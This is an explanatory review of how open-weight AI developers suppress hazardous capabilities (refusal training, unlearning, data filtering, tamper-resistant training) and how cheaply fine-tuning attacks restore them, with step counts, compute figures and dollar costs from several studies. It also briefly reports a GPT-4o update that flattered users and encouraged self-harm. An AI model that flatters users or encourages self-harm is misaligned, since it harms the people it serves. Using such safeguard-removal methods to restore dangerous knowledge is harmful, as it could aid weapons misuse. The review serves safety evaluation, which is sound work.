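# Forecasting the cost of relearning suppressed capabilities for open-weight release decisions

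## What is relearning cost, and why might it decide a release?

Relearning cost is the compute, data and expertise needed to restore a capability that an AI developer suppressed before publishing a model. It matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer may want to publish such a model but worry about one of its capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and so suppress that capability first. Anyone who downloads the model can then try to train it back in. Nobody has found a way to make relearning impossible, but developers can influence the relearning cost, and researchers now commonly use it to judge safeguards on open-weight models.

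### What a developer gives away with the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Some companies publish the weights online, while others let the public use a model only through an app or a programming interface that sends requests to the company's own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes publishing weights from open-source release, because most developers who publish weights don't publish their training code and data.

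Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Open weights let people who could never pay that much study a model, adapt it to a minority language, or run it on their own machines with confidential data. A complete ban on open release would prevent these benefits, which is why there is interest in removing a model's dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they publish them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. If they had found the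 same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

Many of the protections on a hosted model are separate from its weights. The company runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, checks who its customers are, watches for misuse and closes accounts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these protections. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose users removed its filter for offensive pictures by deleting a few lines of code. Casper said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that searching Hugging Face for two slang terms turns up some 7,000 models that people have deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards. Any protection meant to last after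 the model is downloaded therefore has to be in the weights.

### Four ways to suppress a capability

Developers set a model's weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and gains most of its core knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples to make the model follow instructions or to specialise it. Both stages work in much the same way, with a program making small changes to the weights to reduce the model's error on the examples. Anyone who has the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, using other examples. Each method of suppression acts at a different point in this process.

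Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, typically by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. It changes how the model responds to a question about a toxin, for example, but doesn't remove what the model learned about toxins in pretraining.

Unlearning is training applied to a finished model to remove the knowledge itself. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text and keeps that activity steady on ordinary text. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that the same parameters carry hazardous and general knowledge, so adjusting them tends to suppress the hazardous knowledge without erasing it. Fine-tuning can then restore that knowledge, sometimes even with data unrelated to the hazardous subject.

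Pretraining data filtering removes material on the dangerous subject before the model trains on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. Their pipeline flagged documents containing suspect keywords and, in its two-stage version, passed them to a classifier for review. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the stricter version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. But filtering depends on good labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that these are expensive at scale and that hazardous passages often sit inside harmless documents.

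The newest approach confines the knowledge to parameters that the developer deletes before release. Shilov and colleagues let text on the target subject update only a reserved part of the network, then set that part to zero. Mislabelled text does less damage here than under filtering, because much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gave each sensitive subject its own removable module, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run therefore yields both a full model for vetted users and restricted ones for everybody else. Both methods require training the model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router activates a few of many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. They add new experts, move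 the hazardous knowledge into them and disconnect them.

### From prevention to price

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work sufficiently onerous. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues write in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) that they know of no method that definitively prevents further training of open weights. Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker to recover part of the capability even from a model that never saw the filtered-out data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a new defence against harmful fine-tuning, which slowed that training in the paper's tests but did not stop it.

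An attacker with unlimited money could discard the published weights and train a new model on any data they liked, so someone can always undo a safeguard. It therefore makes more sense to base a release decision on what undoing the safeguard would cost and who could pay. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, and relearning cost measures it in units that can be compared with a budget.

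Henderson and colleagues set out this way of thinking in 2022, when they proposed models that would raise the "compute, data, and talent" needed to adapt them to harmful tasks. They also wrote part of it down formally. Let $C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$ be the compute needed to reach performance $p$ on the harmful task, starting from weights $\theta$ and searching over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of training procedures. What an attacker gains by downloading the model is then

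$$C(\mathcal{F}, \theta_{\text{random}}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p),$$

the compute saved compared with starting from random weights. The defender wants this to be zero for the harmful task and large for everything else.

Relearning cost depends on more than the model. It depends on $p$, the test score at which a suppressed capability counts as restored, so a lower $p$ makes the same safeguard look easier to break. It also depends on $\mathcal{F}$, the procedures available to the attacker, which is one reason expertise matters: a skilled attacker has better procedures to choose from. Data needs separate treatment. For an attacker with only a few examples, Henderson and colleagues fix the number of examples and measure how much better the published model learns from them than a random network does. If examples are plentiful, even a random network may eventually learn the task, so the relevant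 measure becomes the compute required.

Their own experiment covered only the data side and used a tiny language model. They trained it to identify people's professions from short biographies while resisting later training to identify gender. An attacker who fine-tuned the resulting model on gender did about as well as one who started from random weights. That is close to the formula's ideal for one narrow classification task, but it is much harder to say whether anything similar holds for a broad body of knowledge in a large model.

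### The attacker, and the point where relearning stops mattering

Whether a relearning cost is high enough to matter depends on the attacker, and this literature usually assumes one with limited compute. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) describes an attacker who has full access to the weights and enough harmful training data, but too little money to train a large language model from scratch. The attacker budget is the maximum number of training steps this person can run. A defence has "strong" resistance if no number of steps pushes the model past a level of harmfulness that the defender has chosen, and "weak" resistance if passing that level takes more steps than the budget allows. If every safeguard eventually gives way, only weak resistance is possible, but it still stops an attacker with that budget.

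Assuming the attacker gets the data for free is a simplification that makes compute look like the whole cost. Real attackers also vary widely. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse, where slowing harmful training is worthwhile in itself, from motivated attackers with varying skill and budgets. Even careful studies assume attackers with very different resources. Roland and colleagues test their models against an attacker with about half a million tokens of text on the removed subject, which they say represents a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues trained on up to 300 million tokens, several hundred times as much. A model that "resists fine-tuning" in one paper may therefore have faced a far weaker attack than a model described the same way in another.

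Raising the relearning cost helps only up to a limit. Henderson and colleagues wanted to make harmful adaptation so costly that an adversary "would rather start from scratch", and beyond that point extra tamper resistance adds no protection because the attacker no longer needs the published weights. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, on open-weight safeguards and biological risk, gives a reason to think the limit is well below the cost of a full training run, because such a run includes a lot of text irrelevant to the misuse, while relearning may need only the relevant part. Another developer's model can also lower the limit, because a malicious user will turn to an equally capable model without the suppression if one is available. This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The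 *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small marginal risks can add up to a large one over successive releases.

The ceiling also falls every year. The essay uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and that hardware gives about 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year. Together these make training roughly 4.2 times cheaper annually. At that rate, Evo 2, a model trained on genomes for an estimated $10 million, would cost less than $100,000 to reproduce within about four years. Reaching that price through hardware gains alone would take more than a decade. The essay treats the algorithmic rate as the less certain of the two. In either case, a safeguard that reached the ceiling on the day of release would protect against fewer people over time.

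### Willingness and knowledge

Developers can suppress a capability by training a model to refuse requests or by filtering its pretraining data, and an attacker has to undo each one differently. Refusal training leaves the capability in the model, so the attacker only has to make the model comply. This is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which researchers reversed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute. A model trained on filtered data may comply with a request but lack the knowledge to give a useful answer, so the attacker has to find text on the subject and train the model on it.

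The distinction between willingness and knowledge also applies to defences. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that filtering out an entire field of science can build a durable safeguard, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Unlearning is harder to place. A model may test as if it lacks the knowledge after unlearning, but if the knowledge is still in the parameters, relearning is closer to recovering it than to learning it for the first time. A low score before release therefore gives little indication of how much effort it would take to raise it, and a measurement of the effort needed to restore willingness can't substitute for one of the effort needed to restore knowledge.

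Relearning cost also doesn't cover every route to harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, which requires no training.

### What a release rule would need

Relearning cost can decide a release only after someone has measured it by trying to restore the capability in the actual weights, with a stated budget and recovery criterion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

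However, a measurement on finished weights comes too late to guide pretraining data filtering, which a developer has to choose before training starts. A wrong choice may mean training the model again. The relearning cost will also keep changing after the weights are published, when the developer can no longer withdraw them. So the rule needs a forecast of that cost, made before the model exists and covering the years in which people will use its weights.

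Finally, a release decision based on relearning cost needs a threshold. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lets the defender choose the acceptable level of harmfulness. A public rule would also have to specify for which attackers a safeguard should make relearning too expensive, and for how long.

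## How is relearning cost measured?

Researchers measure relearning cost by carrying out the attack themselves. They train the model on the suppressed subject, save copies (checkpoints) during training, and give each copy the same test. Plotting the scores against the amount of training gives a recovery curve. A published relearning cost is usually one point on that curve.

### One curve, two readings

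Let $s(c)$ be the highest test score an attacker can reach by spending at most $c$ on training. The relearning cost that Henderson and colleagues defined is then, for one model and one set of training procedures, the smallest budget that reaches the recovery criterion $p$:

$$C(p) = \min\{c : s(c) \geq p\}$$

The alternative is to fix a budget $B$ in advance and report the score $s(B)$, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

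The two readings are inverses, because $s(B) \geq p$ exactly when $C(p) \leq B$. For example, a rule that blocks a release if 10,000 dollars of training can bring the score to 60% is the same as a rule that blocks it if reaching 60% costs 10,000 dollars or less.

This works because $s(c)$ is the best score so far, which never falls, even when the model's score drops during a run. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) checked eleven models every 100 steps during harmful fine-tuning and found that none of them changed steadily in one direction. The best score is the one that matters because an attacker can keep the best checkpoint.

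A test at a single fixed budget gives less information than the whole curve. If the model finishes below the recovery criterion, the relearning cost is higher than the budget, but it could be slightly higher or a thousand times higher. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that safe ratings have the same limitation. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

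Fixed-score measurements also have limited precision, because researchers test the model only at occasional checkpoints. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports each relearning cost as an interval, from the last checkpoint that fell short of the criterion to the first that reached it. For the largest model, the interval was 3,000 to 5,000 steps. Some smaller models had recovered by the first checkpoint, which gives only an upper bound.

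### When does a capability count as restored?

Maiwald and colleagues count a capability as restored once the suppressed model matches an unsuppressed model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. A developer who uses unlearning already has this comparison model, the original, but if the training data was filtered instead, someone has to pay for a second pretraining run to get one.

The training needed to reach parity with a twin doesn't show how capable the twin was. If the twin was far above the level at which the capability becomes dangerous, an attacker could do harm long before reaching parity, and the measured relearning cost would be too high. If the twin was poor at the task, parity could take little training and be harmless. The measured cost also depends on the task. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of training (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations)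 to match its twin at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, but only 4.8 to 7.1 to match it at predicting the effects of mutations.

A fixed benchmark score is attractive for a public rule because it applies equally to every model and doesn't require a matching model trained without suppression. The most common benchmark is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. But a fixed score does not show what the model would have achieved without suppression. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. If the criterion were 60%, even that model would count as lacking the capability, and the cost of reaching 60% would partly reflect how little training the models had received.

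Dahlgren and Muhamed avoid choosing a cut-off. At each step $t$ they multiply the model's safety, defined as one minus its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, by its general capability, defined as its average accuracy on three other tests. Their tamper resistance integral adds up this product over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run. A model whose safeguards last 400 steps therefore scores better than one whose safeguards fail after 50, even if both end up equally unsafe. Multiplying by general capability also penalises a defence that suppresses dangerous answers by badly damaging the model. A version of Llama 3 8B with Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, came last with 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917,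 which means it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably often failing to produce a usable answer.

However, because TRI is an average, it doesn't show how much dangerous capability a model has at the end of the attack. Suppose two models keep the same general capability throughout. One has a safety of 0.75 for the first half of the attack and 0.35 for the second half, while the other stays at 0.55. They get the same TRI, but the first model finishes with 65% accuracy on the dangerous questions and the other with 45%, so an attacker would much prefer the first.

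The TRI also isn't in units of cost, so it can't be compared with an attacker's budget. Small differences in score mean little. A Llama 3 model with another defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, but halving the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. Phi-3-mini scored highest, at 0.358, although it has no tamper defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen synthetic training data may explain this.

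### From training steps to dollars

Many papers report relearning cost in steps. In each step the training program processes a batch of text and then adjusts the weights once. The number of arithmetic operations in a whole run is approximately

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed. The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter to run the model on each token, and about four to work out how to change the weights.

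The protein study shows how to convert this into a dollar cost. Each step used 262,144 tokens, so 3,000 steps come to 786 million tokens and 5,000 steps to 1.31 billion. Multiplying these totals by 6 and by the model's 3 billion parameters gives about 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision used here. Maiwald and colleagues assume that training achieves 34% of this, or about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour. The run therefore takes 12 to 20 hours on one chip and costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour.

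The operation count will stay valid, but the dollar figure depends on the year and the hardware. The 34% utilization is deliberately cautious, since Meta's engineers measured 38 to 43% when training Llama 3. The dollar figure also covers only the successful run, not failed attempts or the work of finding and preparing data.

Step counts from different papers can't be compared unless the batch size and model size are known. The table applies the same conversion to the longest runs in three studies.

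| Study | Parameters | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | ExaFLOPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren and Muhamed (8B models) | 8 billion | 500 | 16,384 | 8 million | 0.4 | about $1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 10,000 | up to 32,768 | 305 million | 13 | about $42 |
| Maiwald and colleagues (largest model) | 3 billion | 5,000 | 262,144 | 1.3 billion | 24 | about $79 |

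O'Brien and colleagues ran an attack with twice as many steps as the one on the protein model, but it used about half as much compute. Even within TamperTest, 500 steps took about 13 times as much compute on the 8-billion-parameter models as on the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

Casper and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of relearning cost; researchers use tokens, steps, compute and effort. They warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Reporting that a model resists 10,000 steps can therefore make it sound well protected, even if that much training costs only $42.

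### Weak attacks and unfinished tests

A recovery curve is meant to show the best an attacker can do with a given budget, but researchers can plot only the results of the attacks they tried. If those attacks were weak, the measured cost is too high. Defenders who test their own safeguards have little incentive to find the most damaging attack, and Casper and colleagues describe a large gap between defenders' results and those of outsiders. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, even the best safeguards last only several hundred steps.

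Qi and colleagues showed how this can happen without anyone making an error. They repeated the original tests of two published defences, TAR and RepNoise, on the models that the developers had released. In the first experiment, they ran each attack five times and changed only the randomness between runs. Before the attacks, the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing. Its developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score before TAR. The developers' results fell within the range of the five runs, so they had reported the results of unlucky attacks as the strength of the defence.

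RepNoise, which is meant to stop a model from relearning how to answer harmful questions, failed in a similar way. At two of the training settings, the worst of five runs left the model nearly as harmful as an undefended model after an attack. Switching to a widely used training program with the same settings made the attacks on both defences more reliable.

An attacker can try again, so occasional failure adds little to the cost. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker pays for five runs on average. The defence has raised the cost fivefold, which may be worthwhile, but it has not stopped the attack.

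More recent work searches for strong attacks systematically. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 different settings for each combination. It reports the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that make a model agree to everything but leave it too incompetent to help. All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures willingness to answer harmful requests, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers are, and does not measure knowledge.

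The search also costs money. Forty full-length runs on the 3-billion-parameter protein model would cost up to about $3,200, compared with $79 for one. A skilled attacker would need fewer trials and so would spend less on the search. Papers that report only the final run omit this part of the relearning cost.

Stopping a test early causes the opposite problem. O'Brien and colleagues ended their attack after 305 million tokens and reported that their filtered models resisted it up to that point, so 305 million tokens is a lower bound on the relearning cost. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost about $50. That is the price of the test, and full recovery could cost more. A forecast fitted to both true costs and lower bounds, without distinguishing them, will underestimate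 the cost for the most resistant models.

### What a rising score may mean

WMDP-Bio is a proxy benchmark. Its questions cover harmless facts in areas such as virology, genetic engineering and the history of bioweapons. Experts chose these facts because someone who knows them is likely to know dangerous things too. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can plan laboratory work, use tools or interpret images. A model that regains its old score has regained the facts, which may or may not be enough to help anyone make a weapon.

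A filtered model whose WMDP-Bio score recovers with further training may not have regained the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark. Their unfiltered model scored about 50%, and guessing scores 25%, so a filtered model could in principle recover most of the gap by learning to pick long answers. The measured relearning cost would then be far too low.

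O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. The first keeps 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and measures how likely the model finds each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. When they attacked their models by altering internal activity rather than weights, the attacks worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but not on the one that scores answers separately. They suspect that the attacked models had picked up tricks for multiple-choice tests.

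O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology texts that they had deliberately filled with errors, hoping to make the dangerous knowledge harder to relearn. Instead, the texts often raised the filtered models' scores. They speculate that biology-themed text was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the questions.

A test's format can also hide a model's knowledge. Qi and colleagues gave an early version of the TAR model the same questions in the chat format that its parent model normally uses, and had people or GPT-4o read off its answers. Its score rose from about 25% to over 45% without any training. The developers independently released a corrected version without this weakness, but it often answered ordinary biology questions with nonsense and scored 5% on a school mathematics test, compared with 74% for the model without TAR.

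### Recovering old knowledge or learning it anew

A rising score can reflect surviving knowledge or new learning. The difference needn't matter to an attacker, but it matters for predicting the cost of restoring a large body of knowledge. If the knowledge is still there, training on a small part of it may bring back the rest. If it is gone, the attacker has to supply all of it, and the cost should grow with the amount.

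Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They assembled facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining data contained nothing about the held-out facts, any knowledge of them must have survived in the weights. Counting the steps to recovery can't show this, because nobody knows in advance how many steps would indicate that knowledge was hidden rather than missing.

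Their measure of recovery is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Both models get the same retraining, so the comparison cancels out any general improvement at answering such questions. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, which means the methods had hidden most of that knowledge rather than removed it.

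As a control, they invented birthdays for made-up people and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It reached at most 31% on the held-out birthdays, little better than guessing. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Unlearning may therefore look much more effective in studies that plant facts this way than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

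The method requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming. A model could also hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by making a model hide some birthdays but recall others. Retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

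In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about some invented authors and tested it on questions about others. The model was older than the questions, so it couldn't have known any of the answers, yet its accuracy on the held-out authors rose significantly, evidently because the questions shared patterns unrelated to the facts. A rise on held-out facts is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge doesn't show the same rise.

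*UNO* (2025) uses such a control for image generators, comparing each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. For handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the control did after the same brief relearning. For celebrity faces, every unlearned model produced more, which suggests that some of the knowledge survived unlearning. These results come from single runs, but they show that a recovery figure is hard to interpret without a control.

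Two unlearning methods are also hard to compare if one lowered the model's score further than the other, because that model then has more to regain. To correct for this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves many checkpoints during unlearning, attacks each with Deeb and Roger's method, and compares those with nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged it too badly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks for this by measuring how much unlearning changed a model's handling of the target subject and of general material. A large change in both suggests collapse rather than tamper resistance. Among eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, those with a large change only on the target subject regained a lot of accuracy after modest retraining. The RMU version gained 27 percentage points. Versions that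 unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing, because they had little to recover.

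## What does it cost to restore a capability suppressed after training?

Restoring a capability that a developer suppressed after training is usually very cheap. Most tests have used models with 8 billion parameters, on which good attacks need a few dozen training steps. At the batch size in Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests, a hundred steps on a model of that size cost about 25 cents.

In 2023, researchers got past the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Unlearning seemed to offer better protection, because a model without the knowledge would be no use to an attacker even if it were willing to help.

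### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU along with the WMDP questions. The method needs a set of hazardous texts to forget and a set of ordinary texts to retain. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the token's activations. RMU trains the model to move these activations towards a meaningless random target when the text is hazardous, and to leave them where they were when it is ordinary. In simplified form, it minimises

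$$\underbrace{\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{hazardous text}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{ordinary text}}$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $h_0(t)$ is its value in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets the size of the target and $\alpha$ sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The later layers then receive noise instead of the information they need to answer a question about virology.

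Before any attack, RMU works well. In Che and colleagues' version, it lowered Llama 3 8B's WMDP-Bio score from 70% to 26%, close to guessing, while general knowledge test scores fell only from 64% to 59%. But *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can interpret the changes RMU makes to the weights, so a developer can't inspect them to check that the knowledge is gone.

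*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduces circuit breaking, which is closely related to RepNoise. Its main technique, representation rerouting (RR), pushes the activations for harmful text towards a right angle with their original direction, while RepNoise is meant to make them look like random noise. Other methods work on the model's predictions. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the model's error on hazardous text while lowering it on ordinary text, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats hazardous text like an answer a human rater has rejected.

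According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), the original work on RMU, an unlearning method, already showed that fine-tuning on the full set of hazardous texts could restore the capability. Attackers may not need those texts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) retrained models on ordinary web text after RMU and another unlearning method, and their biology scores returned to about the original level, usually within 100 steps.

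Che and colleagues limited fine-tuning attacks much more tightly, to 16 steps and 128 examples, and tested them on eight methods. The strongest tampering attack raised the scores of the RMU model from 26% to 57%, the RR model from 26% to 66%, and a model treated with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) from 24% to 71%, slightly above the original model's score. For six of the eight methods, a single training step added more than 25 percentage points.

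### Training against simulated attackers

TAR did much better in those tests. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points, and the highest score after any tampering attack was 36%. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) had reported that TAR safeguards could survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round of training, the program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps to recover the dangerous knowledge. It then measures how well the attacked version handles hazardous text and adjusts the weights from before the attack, so that the same kind of attack will work less well next time. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. The full objective is

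$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the average success of the simulated attacks, and the second penalises damage to the model's general abilities. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between them. TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because it is impractical to calculate exactly how a change to the starting weights would affect the result of 64 further steps.

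The definition of "success" in the first term mattered a lot. Henderson and colleagues trained their model to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the error rose sharply during the first few attack steps and then fell again, so an attacker only had to continue the attack. TAR instead trains the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, which eventually blocked the simulated attacks at every step.

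In the conference version of the paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tested TAR against 26 attackers, most of whom trained for 500 steps. The average WMDP-Bio score after an attack was 35%, compared with 65% for RMU and 71% for an undefended model. Eighteen attacks left the model at 30% or below, but four brought it to 60% or more. An attacker would choose the most successful attack, which reached 68%, so TAR failed in its developers' own tests. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weaker against some kinds of attack not used in its training, and showed that they could patch particular weaknesses.

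TAR also damages the model, whose score on general knowledge outside biology fell from 67% to 55%. Che and colleagues trained their own TAR model and found that it struggled to write fluently. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original model. They concluded that its resistance was unremarkable because it had little capability left to protect.

### The 2026 re-test

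A test limited to 16 steps gives only a lower bound on the number of steps needed to restore a capability if the suppression method survives it. Rosati and colleagues allowed up to 510 steps and counted the capability as restored once the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. They used five attackers that differed only in how far each training step moved the weights, and ran each attack three times. The table shows their results for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and its ranges cover the four stronger attackers. NPO-SAM is a variant of NPO that looks for weights where small changes have little effect.

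| Method (all 8 billion parameters) | Score before attack | Steps to recovery | Score reached | Result for the weakest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48% | 10–30 | 61–65% | 61% after 93 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 20–33 | 62–67% | 61% after 120 steps |
| RR (circuit breaking) | 25% | 23–33 | 61–64% | 60% after 300 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 23–40 | 63–65% | 56% after 510 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30–40 | 62–65% | 47% after 510 steps |
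| NPO | 28% | 40–66 | 61–63% | 51% after 510 steps |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 43–73 | 61–65% | 46% after 510 steps |
| GradDiff | 23% | 50–223 | 57–62% | 44% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 66–126 | 61–64% | 31% after 510 steps |

Relearning took about 20 to 90 steps for every method except TAR, apart from one GradDiff result of 223 steps. That result is an average of three runs, one of which evidently reached the step limit without recovering. The researchers seem to have checked scores every ten steps, so the small differences between ELM, RR and RMU mean little. TAR lasted two to three times as long as RMU, which is a real improvement but adds only cents to the attacker's cost. A model trained on filtered data lasted longer than any of them.

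The undefended model also needed 10 to 30 steps, because it started at only 48%. Some of the training in every row may therefore go into learning how to answer this kind of question, which an attacker would have to do even without a safeguard. For the attacker that moved the weights furthest per step, the undefended model took 10 steps, ELM took 20, RMU took 23 and TAR took 66, so ELM and RMU added only 10 and 13 steps.

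After 510 steps, the weakest attacker had raised TAR's score by only two points. Researchers who used only that attacker would have reported that TAR resisted more than 500 steps.

### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning could delete a capability, cover it with something else, or strengthen a different capability that the model then uses instead. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) investigated this in models small and simple enough to see what had changed inside them.

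One of Jain and colleagues' models could count how often a particular letter appears in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using examples in which the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant. The original skill was still there, with a small correction on top that they call a "wrapper", although from outside it looked as if the model had swapped one skill for another.

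These wrappers appeared in models that had learned their skills from data as well as in models with hand-built skills. Removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to bring the old behaviour back. A simple classifier could still read the old answer from the model's activations, and further fine-tuning revived the capability within a few steps. Tests on language models trained on simple children's stories gave similar results. These models are all much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, but a wrapper would explain why a single training step can restore so much in the larger model, since the attacker would only have to undo the wrapper.

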